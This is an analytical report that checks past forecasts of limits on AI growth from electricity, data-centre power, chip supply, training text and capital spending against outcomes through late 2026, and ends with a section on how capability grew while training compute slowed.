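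Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025 and that companies installed 2.7 times as much new computing as in 2024. Based on its count of chip sales, growth has averaged about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so 2025 was close to an ordinary year. If many buyers had been unable to switch on their chips, they would have had good reason to postpone orders, but there is no sign of this in the sales data.

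Musk's forecast went wrong partly because he overestimated demand. At the same conference, he estimated that the AI computing capacity coming online was growing tenfold every six months, or a hundredfold a year. At that rate, almost any electricity system would quickly run short, but new capacity grew only about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards. He was more accurate about transformers, which did become scarce.

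In January 2026 Musk changed the date of his forecast, saying that "maybe even later this year" the industry would produce more chips than it could turn on (Fortune, 2026). The year ends in a few weeks, but the forecast will be hard to judge because companies seldom disclose how many chips are waiting for power.

The research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that power shortages would constrain 40% of existing AI data centres by 2027. According to Capacity Media's *AI boom could leave 40% of data centres power-starved by 2027*, Gartner analyst Bob Johnson also expected shortages to limit the growth of new data centres from 2026. The first prediction is still open and rather vague, since a data centre can be "operationally constrained" in many ways, but the second can be checked against Gartner's later figures.

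ITPro's *Power supply shortages are a ticking time bomb for data center operators* reports the Gartner forecast behind the warning, which was that AI servers would need 335 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 401 in 2026 and 500 in 2027. In a June release, Gartner (2026) forecast 95, 175 and 258 TWh for the same years. Gartner must have changed its definition, because the old series starts at 195 TWh in 2023 and the new one implies only about 52 in 2024.

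The increases are more informative than the levels. The old forecast had demand rising by 165 TWh between 2025 and 2027, and the new one has consumption rising by 163 TWh. If these figures are comparable despite the change of definition, data centres are on course to get roughly the increase in electricity that Gartner had thought utilities could not supply in time.

Gartner's 2026 release also states that AI capacity is "now constrained by power availability". Yet it forecasts that AI servers' electricity use will grow 84% in 2026, the same rate as in 2025. Both can be true if companies would have expanded even faster with more power. But such a constraint doesn't change an extrapolated trend until the growth rate falls.

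Gartner expects growth in AI servers' electricity use to fall from 84% to 48% in 2027, bringing the total to 258 TWh. Another year of 84% growth would bring it to 322 TWh, so Gartner's forecast amounts to a downward adjustment of 0.10 orders of magnitude. The forecast will prove more accurate than the extrapolation if AI servers use less than about 288 TWh in 2027, the geometric mean of the two figures.

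### The largest sites

In September 2024 the largest AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, had the computing power of 100,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the record rose to 200,000 in February 2025, 470,000 that December and 760,000 in May 2026, doubling every seven months. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

The trend available to forecasters at the time was slower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025, found that the computing power of the leading systems had doubled every nine months and their electricity use every year. Extending the nine-month doubling from Colossus 1's 200,000 H100-equivalents gives 1.0 million for November 2026, which is 0.17 orders of magnitude too low. Lowering the forecast to account for a power shortage would have increased the error.

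Power also grew slightly faster than its old trend of doubling every year. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 1 needed about 300 megawatts (MW) after its expansion. Doubling that every year from February 2025 gives 1.0 gigawatts (GW) for November 2026, but the largest sites now have 1.2 or 1.3 GW.

More detailed forecasts were less accurate on timing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used satellite images, permits and company statements to predict when five sites would pass 1 GW of total power. A year later, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimated only the power available to computing hardware, known as IT power. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others to get a site's total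 power, mainly to allow for cooling. The ranking puts Abilene third, so the two sites without their own figures must have less than its 824 MW.

| Site | Predicted to pass 1 GW | IT power, November 2026 | Approximate total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW |
| xAI Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW | 1.3 GW |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026 | Below 824 MW | Below 1.0 GW |
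| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Below 824 MW | Below 1.0 GW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.0–1.2 GW |

By these estimates, only two or three of the five had passed 1 GW by November. Sites with estimates near 1 GW could be above or below it, because Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Colossus 2 was clearly late. In April 2026 it had 560,000 H100-equivalents, little more than a third of its present size, which implies total power of roughly 0.5 GW. It probably didn't reach 1 GW before July, five months behind the forecast. But Epoch AI's prediction that it would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, was almost exactly right. At a ten-month doubling time, a five-month delay amounts to 0.15 orders of magnitude, so a forecaster who ignored construction delays would have made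 only a small error.

Announced plans are a much worse guide to what will be built than sites under construction. In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 GW of US data-centre campuses planned for 2026 were under construction, and treats this as evidence of a power shortage. It may be, but developers also announce projects that they never seriously start. Epoch AI's list avoids much of this problem by including a planned site only after construction has begun.

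### How companies got power in two years

The wait to connect a new US power plant to the grid averages five years, but data centers took or were projected to take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's 2025 figures.

Epoch AI counts the two years from when land clearing becomes visible or a permit shows that work has begun. A company may have spent years before that buying land, applying for a grid connection and ordering transformers. The figure therefore describes how fast a well-prepared company can build, and a company that decides today to build a gigawatt site should expect to wait longer.

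Some companies also generated their own electricity. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, reports that the first 100,000 chips at xAI's Colossus 1 needed about 150 MW and that the cluster drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand. When xAI doubled the cluster, it used gas generators to cover the shortfall until the grid could supply 300 MW. Horton reports that the Colossus sites have used dozens of portable gas turbines.

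Companies accept noisy, expensive generators because leaving chips idle can cost them even more. Epoch AI put the cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year as the year before, hardware that sits idle for six months loses about 14% of its value, or $4 billion per gigawatt, before counting lost revenue.

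Using gas turbines to get around the grid works less well as more companies do it. Horton writes that waits of more than five years are now common for large turbines, and that even portable ones are taking longer to get. xAI's success shows that one company could get around the grid in 2024 and 2025, but it is weaker evidence that the whole industry can do so at ten times the scale.

Spending more also does little to overcome political opposition. New York State has placed a moratorium on new data centres, and two members of Congress have proposed a national moratorium for sites above 20 MW. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening constraints in the US, although American projects still move faster than those in most other countries.

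### Power forecasts that are still open

The EPRI paper forecasts the power needed for the largest training run from three growth rates:

Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

If training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, while hardware becomes 33% more efficient and runs get 10% longer each year, the power needed for training must grow 2.9-fold a year (4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10)). It grew 2.2-fold a year in the past because runs were lengthening faster. These two rates give a range of 4 to 16 GW for 2030. The forecast is close to pure extrapolation, since Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

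The table lists this and other forecasts that nobody can score yet. The International Energy Agency's figure comes from Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date made | Quantity | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | Largest training run, 2028 | 1–2 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | Largest training run, 2030 | 4–16 GW |
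| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | US AI data centres, 2030 | More than 50 GW |
| Gartner | June 2026 | All data centres worldwide, 2030 | 290 GW, over 1,200 TWh a year |
| IEA | November 2026 | All data centres worldwide, 2030 | About 1,000 TWh a year |

Gartner's and the IEA's figures differ by only 0.08 orders of magnitude, but the two organisations use them differently. Gartner expects grid supply to fall short of what the data centres companies want to build will need. The IEA's figure comes from its Stated Policies Scenario, which, like its old solar scenarios, is not a prediction. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA also counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 GW and finds that power supply is barely keeping up.

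Sites already under construction could supply the training run forecast for 2028. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW of IT power by the second quarter of that year, or about 2.7 GW in total. Its first phase opened roughly on schedule in spring 2026, but Epoch AI now expects the site to be completed later than its earlier estimate of September 2027. A 4 GW run in 2030 would need a larger site or several linked ones. EPRI reports that developers have already synchronised training between data centres 15 to 50 miles apart.

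Current plans are an early sign that single sites may fall behind their trend. If IT power doubled every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, it would reach about 3.6 GW in mid-2028. Fairwater's planned 2.3 GW is 0.2 orders of magnitude below that. A company could still exceed Fairwater's plan by starting a bigger site soon, but building one takes about two years, so little time is left.

Horton's argument is about the 2030s. US AI data centres would grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030 and, at the same pace, to 500 GW in 2035, when they would use more electricity than all American customers buy today. Large sites need high-voltage transformers, which manufacturers build to order and have recently taken five years or more to deliver. Solar panels and batteries are quick to make and could run a 100 MW site off the grid, but Horton thinks a gigawatt site would need the same transformers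 for its private network.

Manufacturers could build more factories, and some have started to. But they remember how the previous boom ended, and those that doubt the AI boom will last have good reason to make customers wait instead. US companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, then demand for equipment collapsed. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed plants and cut a tenth of its transformer staff.

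This is a better argument than the warnings about 2025 because it explains why high prices might fail to bring enough new supply, though it doesn't establish that they will fail. An order placed now with a five-year wait would arrive in late 2031, in time for most of the growth Horton describes. The outcome depends on whether AI companies commit money to power equipment years before they need it, as Horton urges.

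The starting point of 5 GW may also be too low. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW, including cooling and other equipment. If half of those chips are in the US, as EPRI assumes, they would need up to 15 GW. Actual use was lower, because some chips were still awaiting installation and few run at full power all the time. But from 15 GW, growth of only 35% a year would reach 50 GW by the end of 2029, and the grid would come under strain earlier than Horton's figures suggest.

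### The chip surge of 2023

Chips were the scarcer input in 2023, when advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited Nvidia's production of H100s. Nvidia's sales of H100s and the closely related H200s still rose from about 57,000 in the first quarter to 151,000, 260,000 and 422,000 in the next three, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table compares two forecasts of how much these quarterly sales would grow between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The first continues the 2023 rate. The second uses the geometric midpoint of the 30–100% yearly growth that Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed because of limits on packaging and memory. Errors are in orders of magnitude.

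| Forecast | Growth over two years | Actual growth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 rate continues | 36-fold | 6.3-fold | +0.76 |
| Limited by packaging and memory | 2.6-fold | 6.3-fold | −0.38 |
| Geometric average of the two | 9.7-fold | 6.3-fold | +0.19 |

The lowered forecast had half the extrapolation's error. McNees's ratio J is 1.5, which means the adjustment was in the right direction but 50% too large. Actual growth exceeded even the fourfold growth at the top of Epoch AI's range.

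Two things weaken the result. Epoch AI's range may refer to the number of chips, not their computing power, and it was more accurate by that measure. Nvidia's sales of H100s, H200s and the newer B200 slightly more than doubled during 2024, just above the top of the range. The extrapolation was also easy to beat, because one year of growth right after ChatGPT's release was a poor basis for a trend line, and Epoch AI made its assumption in August 2024, when the slowdown had already begun.

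### A binding limit or the end of a surge

Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the H100 and to the demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sales of a new product start from almost nothing (Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022), so no later year can match the growth rate of the first full year. OpenAI's 2018 trend line for training compute included a similar one-off jump.

Growth since 2024 fits this explanation. If a shortage of packaging or memory had been getting worse, growth should have kept falling, but it has stayed near 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. Nvidia still recorded no sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

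Other suppliers have filled part of the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. A forecaster who tracked only Nvidia would have missed this increase. But Google's chips are only a partial substitute for Nvidia's, because both depend on TSMC's factories and a shortage there would affect both companies.

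Buyers may still be unable to get all the chips they want. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the world's capacity to run a large model grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people ask for grows about tenfold. Epoch AI estimated that the newest Nvidia chips could produce 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, and that demand might be 200 million to 4 billion. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, demand is 0.55 orders of magnitude below supply, and the gap shrinks by 0.47 orders of magnitude a year, so demand would catch up in about 14 months, or early 2027. The ranges are wide enough to put the date anywhere from before 2026 to 2030. Anthropic had already cut users' quotas at peak hours by May 2026.

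Growth therefore fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold mostly because a surge ended, though chip supply probably still keeps AI computing below what customers would buy. This shortage is no reason to lower the 2.5-fold rate, because Epoch AI measured that rate largely while chips were already scarce.

Even if sales grow at a steady rate, the total stock of AI computing will grow more slowly for a while. Suppose the stock was 1 unit at the end of 2024 and 3 at the end of 2025, so companies added 2 units that year. If additions grow 2.5-fold each year, companies add 5 units in 2026 and 12.5 in 2027. The stock reaches 8 and then 20.5, so its yearly growth falls from threefold to 2.7-fold and then 2.6-fold. Someone who saw only the totals might blame a new shortage, although supply kept growing at the same rate.

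### Why some shortages eased and others lasted

Lead time, the number of suppliers and the availability of substitutes may explain which shortages ease. The table applies them to five cases, including the heat problem that stopped processor clock speeds from rising.

| Limit | Time to add supply | Suppliers | Substitute | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips, 2023 | Months | One | Older and rival chips | Sales rose more than sevenfold in nine months |
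| US grid connections | About five years | Usually one local utility | On-site gas, sites elsewhere | Delays of months at some sites |
| Large gas turbines | More than five years | Few | Portable turbines, with growing waits | No visible slowdown in total growth |
| High-voltage transformers | Five years or more | Few | None at gigawatt scale, according to Horton | No visible slowdown in total growth |
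| Heat in processors | No single solution in sight | Does not apply | None for clock speed | Growth stopped |

The number of suppliers explains little here. Nvidia was the only company selling the H100, yet output rose faster than almost anyone could have expected, because Nvidia and its manufacturers could expand within months and had strong incentives to do so. A single supplier is a bigger risk when it doesn't want to expand, which is Horton's worry about transformer makers.

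A long lead time was also a poor predictor on its own. Grid connections took five years, but xAI needed them less than forecasters assumed because it could burn gas. The availability of substitutes fit the cases best. Processor designers had no substitute for clock speed, and its growth stopped even though the industry had years of warning and plenty of money.

Five cases picked after the event can't establish a rule, and the two with the longest waits have not yet had time to slow growth. High-voltage transformers are the most useful case to watch. If Horton is right that gigawatt sites need them, and deliveries still take five years, companies that have not ordered by now will struggle to open new sites before 2031. If gigawatt sites keep opening on two-year schedules in 2028 and 2029, either companies ordered transformers early or engineers found a substitute Horton did not foresee.

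## Forecast shortages of data and capital against what happened

Forecasters have also predicted that AI developers would run out of text to train on or money to spend. Both shortages are harder to observe than a late delivery of an electrical transformer, because developers rarely disclose their training data and the money available for AI depends on what investors expect to earn from it. But researchers published estimates in 2022 and 2024 of when the text would run out, and analysts regularly publish forecasts of AI spending, so there are specific predictions to check.

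### The predicted end of high-quality text

The best-known data forecast compares the amount of text that people have written with the size of the largest training sets. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated the stock of text from three existing training sets. Books, scientific papers and code made up 30–50% of a typical high-quality set, so they added up how much of each exists in digital form and scaled up the total. This gave about 9 trillion words (range 4.6 to 17 trillion), growing 4–5% a year.

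The largest training sets held about 2 trillion words in October 2022 and were doubling every 16 months, or growing 1.7-fold a year. The stock of high-quality text was therefore 0.65 orders of magnitude larger, and the gap was closing by about 0.21 orders of magnitude a year, so training sets would match the stock in about three years, in late 2025. The researchers' simulations gave an earlier median date of mid-2024, and they concluded that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Lower-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050.

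Villalobos and colleagues thought that AI progress might then slow, but they doubted that their model captured everything that mattered. Developers might learn to use data more efficiently, or AI-generated text might make the supply almost unlimited.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The 2024 version of the study forecast a later date. Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% range), most likely around 2028.

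Two research findings account for most of the change. The 2022 estimate was about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half of it from selected sources such as books and papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than those sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other researchers found that models can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it another two- to fivefold. Together, these findings raised the estimate 10- to 25-fold, out of a total increase of about 30-fold.

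A stock 30 times larger delayed the forecast shortage by only four years, because training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year (log 30 ÷ log 2.4 = 3.9). At the 1.7-fold yearly growth estimated in 2022, the delay would have been more than six years. Rapid growth also limits how much time other sources of text could add. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and private messages could raise the unfiltered total to 3 quadrillion tokens but would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also thought that using such data would violate people's privacy and probably lead to lawsuits.

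The 2022 forecast was roughly right about when developers would want that much text. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 200 tokens for each of its 70 billion parameters, ten times what the 20-token rule recommends. That comes to about 14 trillion tokens. Meta released the model in April 2024, so a single training set passed the 2022 estimate of the high-quality stock within months of the median date. The text didn't run out, because there was far more of it than the researchers had thought.

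Using the 2022 stock as a ceiling on training compute would have produced a large error. Under the 20-token rule, 10 trillion tokens support a run of 0.3 × (10¹³)², or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 used 17 times as much in 2025, so the ceiling would have been 1.2 orders of magnitude too low. The six-month doubling trend available in 2022 was only 0.4 orders of magnitude too low. Villalobos and colleagues did not publish such a ceiling. One reason to avoid it is that developers don't keep to the 20-token rule, as the Llama figures show.

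### What developers trained on instead

Developers first got more out of the text they had. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, while better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. These runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from lower-quality text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers must repeat it dozens of times, which makes models worse.

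Developers also began to train on synthetic data, which is text written by AI systems, though forecasters were sceptical of it. In 2024 Epoch AI wrote that it had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argued that it could not solve the shortage alone, partly because it lacks the variety of human language. In September 2026 Patel and Han wrote that AI companies were obviously using it widely, but the two had not tested whether it can enlarge a training set without harming the model.

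Mathematics and coding have an advantage because a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning on these tasks, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The model produces its own practice material, so developers need good problems and reliable checks instead of more web pages. Companies trained their reasoning models this way, and according to Transformer, those models drew their attention away from larger initial training runs.

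For other subjects, developers buy data. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were already racing to secure high-quality sources and sometimes paying for them. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reported that by July 2026 AI companies were ordering 1,000 to 1 million used books at a time, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) reports that revenue grew 18-fold at Snorkel AI, which sells ready-made training sets, and that investors valued the company at more than $3.5 billion. To build the sets, experts write rules for labelling examples, software applies the rules to many records, and AI-generated examples fill the gaps.

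There is less evidence that images and video have replaced text. 姚 cites Mecka AI, which pays for recordings of people making coffee or repairing machines, but Mecka AI sells them to makers of humanoid robots. The leading language model developers publish too little about their training sets for outsiders to tell how much they rely on such material.

### Whether the data limit arrived

Some leading developers have probably come close to using all the good public text. Patel and Han write that frontier models now train on up to 100 times as much data per parameter as under the 20-token rule, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If a developer spent Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP entirely on initial training, it would need about 40 trillion tokens under that rule, 130 trillion at ten times the ratio and 410 trillion at 100 times. The last figure exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock.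 Epoch AI's 2024 model also projected that developers would exhaust the stock in 2025 if they trained this way.

Researchers now treat scarce data as a practical problem. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) states that the field is entering "a new data-constrained regime" and proposes training several models on the same limited text and combining their predictions. This method keeps improving results as compute grows.

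But a shortage of text did not obviously hold back training. The record for training compute rose about 500-fold between early 2022 and July 2025, a period that includes the years when text would have run out under the first forecast. Scarce text may be one reason nobody has announced a larger run since. If extra text were hard to find, reasoning would be a better use of chips. The evidence fits a limit that arrived roughly when the 2024 study predicted, and that developers had largely worked around by then.

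In 2024, companies spent far more on compute than on data, and Epoch AI expected that to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Spending is still nowhere near reversing. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, almost three times the value of the data company Snorkel AI.

### Forecasts of AI spending

Most of the money for AI data centres comes from a few very large cloud and platform companies, often called hyperscalers. Their capital expenditure (capex) includes some spending unrelated to AI, but analysts forecast it every quarter and the companies report what they actually spent.

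According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the average analyst forecast at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that capital spending would grow about 20%, but it grew more than 50% in each year. The table compares those forecasts, and analysts' December 2025 forecast of $527 billion for 2026, with an extrapolation that repeats the previous year's growth. The yearly totals come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, and the 2026 total is still an estimate. Errors are in orders of magnitude.

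| Year | Previous year's growth repeated | Analysts' forecast | Outcome | Error of extrapolation | Error of analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $149 billion | $185 billion | $241 billion | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| 2025 | $377 billion | $289 billion | $416 billion | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| 2026 | $718 billion | $527 billion | $777 billion (estimate) | −0.03 | −0.17 |

The analysts' forecast for 2024 was more accurate than the extrapolation, because the extrapolation continued a slight dip in spending from 2023. For 2025 and 2026, the extrapolation was much more accurate. All six forecasts were too low. Some totals include Oracle and others don't, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

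The result is similar for the four largest spenders alone. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In August 2025 analysts expected them to spend $402 billion in 2026, Morningstar reported, though some at the broker Roth called that figure conservative. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Those plans total about $740 billion, which is 80% more than in 2025 and 0.27 orders of magnitude above the August 2025 forecast.

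Predictions that funding would run out are harder to score because they seldom included an amount or a date. In July 2024, Goldman Sachs strategists reported growing concern among investors that technology companies were overspending, according to InvestmentNews' *Is big tech spending too much on AI?* (2024). The companies would "eventually be required to prove" that the investment produced revenue. A forecast of an early ceiling based on this concern would have been badly wrong, since spending more than tripled between 2024 and 2026.

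By December 2025, the Goldman Sachs team, whose earlier warnings had pointed to lower spending, was adjusting upward. AI investment equalled about 0.8% of US GDP, while earlier technology booms had peaked at 1.5% or more, so the team thought 2026 spending could exceed the average forecast by as much as $200 billion. That would bring spending to $727 billion, the top of the team's range and very close to what the four companies later planned.

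Analysts still expect growth to stop soon. Vanguard's figures show spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same amount each year through 2030, much like the IEA's flat forecasts for solar power. If growth in 2027 matched growth in 2026, spending would reach about $1.45 trillion. If 2027 spending is below about $1.26 trillion, the geometric mean of the two figures, the analysts' forecast will have been closer than the one based on continued growth.

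### What AI companies earn and spend on computing

The case for continued spending depends on customers paying for AI. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose another 3.5-fold, from $30 billion to $105 billion, by August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). That is faster than the two- to threefold yearly growth that Epoch AI relied on in *AI in 2030*.

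The combined figure is only approximate. Axios reported in October that Anthropic counts sales made through partners in full, which OpenAI ordinarily does not.

Computing bills have grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, well above its computing bill. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in about $10 billion that quarter, less than the average of $12.5 billion a quarter implied by Brockman's figure.

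You and Bye offer two explanations for the acceleration in 2026. AI coding agents may have become useful enough late in 2025 to cause a one-off surge, as ChatGPT did in 2023 before revenue growth slowed in 2024. Alternatively, each new level of ability may attract a new wave of customers.

### Signs of strain in late 2026

One dated forecast of financial strain was accurate. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capex was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, so capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that this had already begun in the second quarter. At those growth rates, a one-quarter error is only about 0.04 orders of magnitude. The dates for individual companies were less accurate. Epoch AI's trends put the crossover in early 2027 for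 Alphabet and later that year for Meta, but The Next Web reported in October 2026 that both already had negative free cash flow.

The companies kept spending after they crossed that line because they could raise money elsewhere. FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and large leases. In June Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of shares and related securities, and another $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Free cash flow therefore shows when a company starts to depend on outside investors, but it is a poor upper limit for a spending forecast.

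OpenAI and Anthropic depend on them even more, and their growth has become less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though the company says it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short to establish a trend. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, according to Fortune, though growing 47% every quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year.

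Anthropic has also promised to spend more than it now earns. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports commitments of more than $895 billion, mostly for infrastructure. About $448 billion of the total falls due before the end of 2030. That averages roughly $105 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Much of the revenue comes from customers who pay by usage and have no long-term contract. Rubio-Licht attributes most of the quarter's $23.3 billion net loss to computing costs, but Fortune attributes most of it to an accounting charge on convertible notes. The operating loss was $567 million.

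Share prices fell sharply in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters cited worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Nasdaq dropped again on 4 December, to slightly below its 5 November level.

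The fall came after the companies had set their 2026 budgets, so this year's total is weak evidence of its effect. The companies had raised their plans through earlier scares. Their shares slid when they announced large increases in February, according to LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name*. By October, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had each raised their plans by another 10–16%.

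### How capital differs from power, chips and data

Funding for AI depends on what investors expect it to earn, so forecasts can change how much is available. If lenders believe AI revenue will keep tripling, they finance data centres, which let developers train better models and serve more customers. If they come to believe that funding is about to run out, they charge more or refuse to lend, and it does run out. Predicting a shortage of electrical transformers, by contrast, doesn't change how long one takes to build. Meta's shares fell 5–7% after a newspaper reported only that the company was considering a share sale.

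Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows how expectations of growth can let a company spend far more than it earns. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors then committed nearly $50 billion in debt. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover most lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders without that protection, who are also last in line for repayment, receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest protected group.

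Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. That was reasonable in August, since investors had lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee. But The Information says capital is replacing compute as the main bottleneck. Neither gives a figure that would settle the matter. The guarantees are also less reassuring than they look, because Broadcom and Google earn money from AI demand too. If that demand fell far enough for Anthropic to miss its payments, their income would probably be falling as well.

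Funding can also shrink faster than the supply of power or chips. Power plants and chips keep working after investors lose confidence, but money that lenders have not yet paid out can stop within months. Investors are paying out the chip loan, for example, in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. The last great telecoms boom ended in a collapse of investment. Goldman Sachs calculated that AI spending of $700 billion in 2026 would match that boom's peak relative to the economy, and the companies now plan to spend more.

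A modest downward adjustment is therefore a poor way to allow for a funding shortage. Suppose spending has an 80% chance of growing 70% next year and a 20% chance of halving. The weighted average of the two on a logarithmic scale is growth of about 33%, which would be wrong in either case. A forecaster who keeps the 70% trend and states the chance of a reversal separately gives readers more useful information. If the trend then held for several years in a row, that would not show that the 20% was too high.

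## Whether slower growth in computing has meant slower growth in capability

A forecaster who expects money, power, chips or data to run short still has to estimate how much the shortage will slow the growth of AI's abilities. Whitfill and colleagues assume the effect is proportional, so that halving growth in computing halves growth in the time horizon. Events since GPT-4 partly test this assumption. For two and a half years, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, yet their abilities improved faster than before.

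### How ability can grow faster than computing

Capability depends on both how much computing developers have and how well they use it. Researchers may find a better algorithm without running larger experiments. Developers can move chips from work where extra computing no longer helps much to work where it still does. Better software or more suitable chips can produce more answers from the same number of arithmetic operations. Any of these could keep capability growing at its old pace for a while after growth in computing slowed.

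Moving chips between the two stages of training has mattered most so far. A language model learns to predict text in pretraining, then to follow instructions and solve problems in post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until around September 2024, when researchers developed methods for "reasoning" models that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

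Suppose a run uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for post-training. Tripling pretraining raises the total from 101 to 301, while tripling post-training raises it to only 103. A developer can get a similar improvement by tripling post-training, using 2% more total compute instead of about three times as much.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. In Epoch AI's illustrative figures, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training with the new methods could produce a model as good as one that had cost $200 million to pretrain and the same amount as the new model to post-train.

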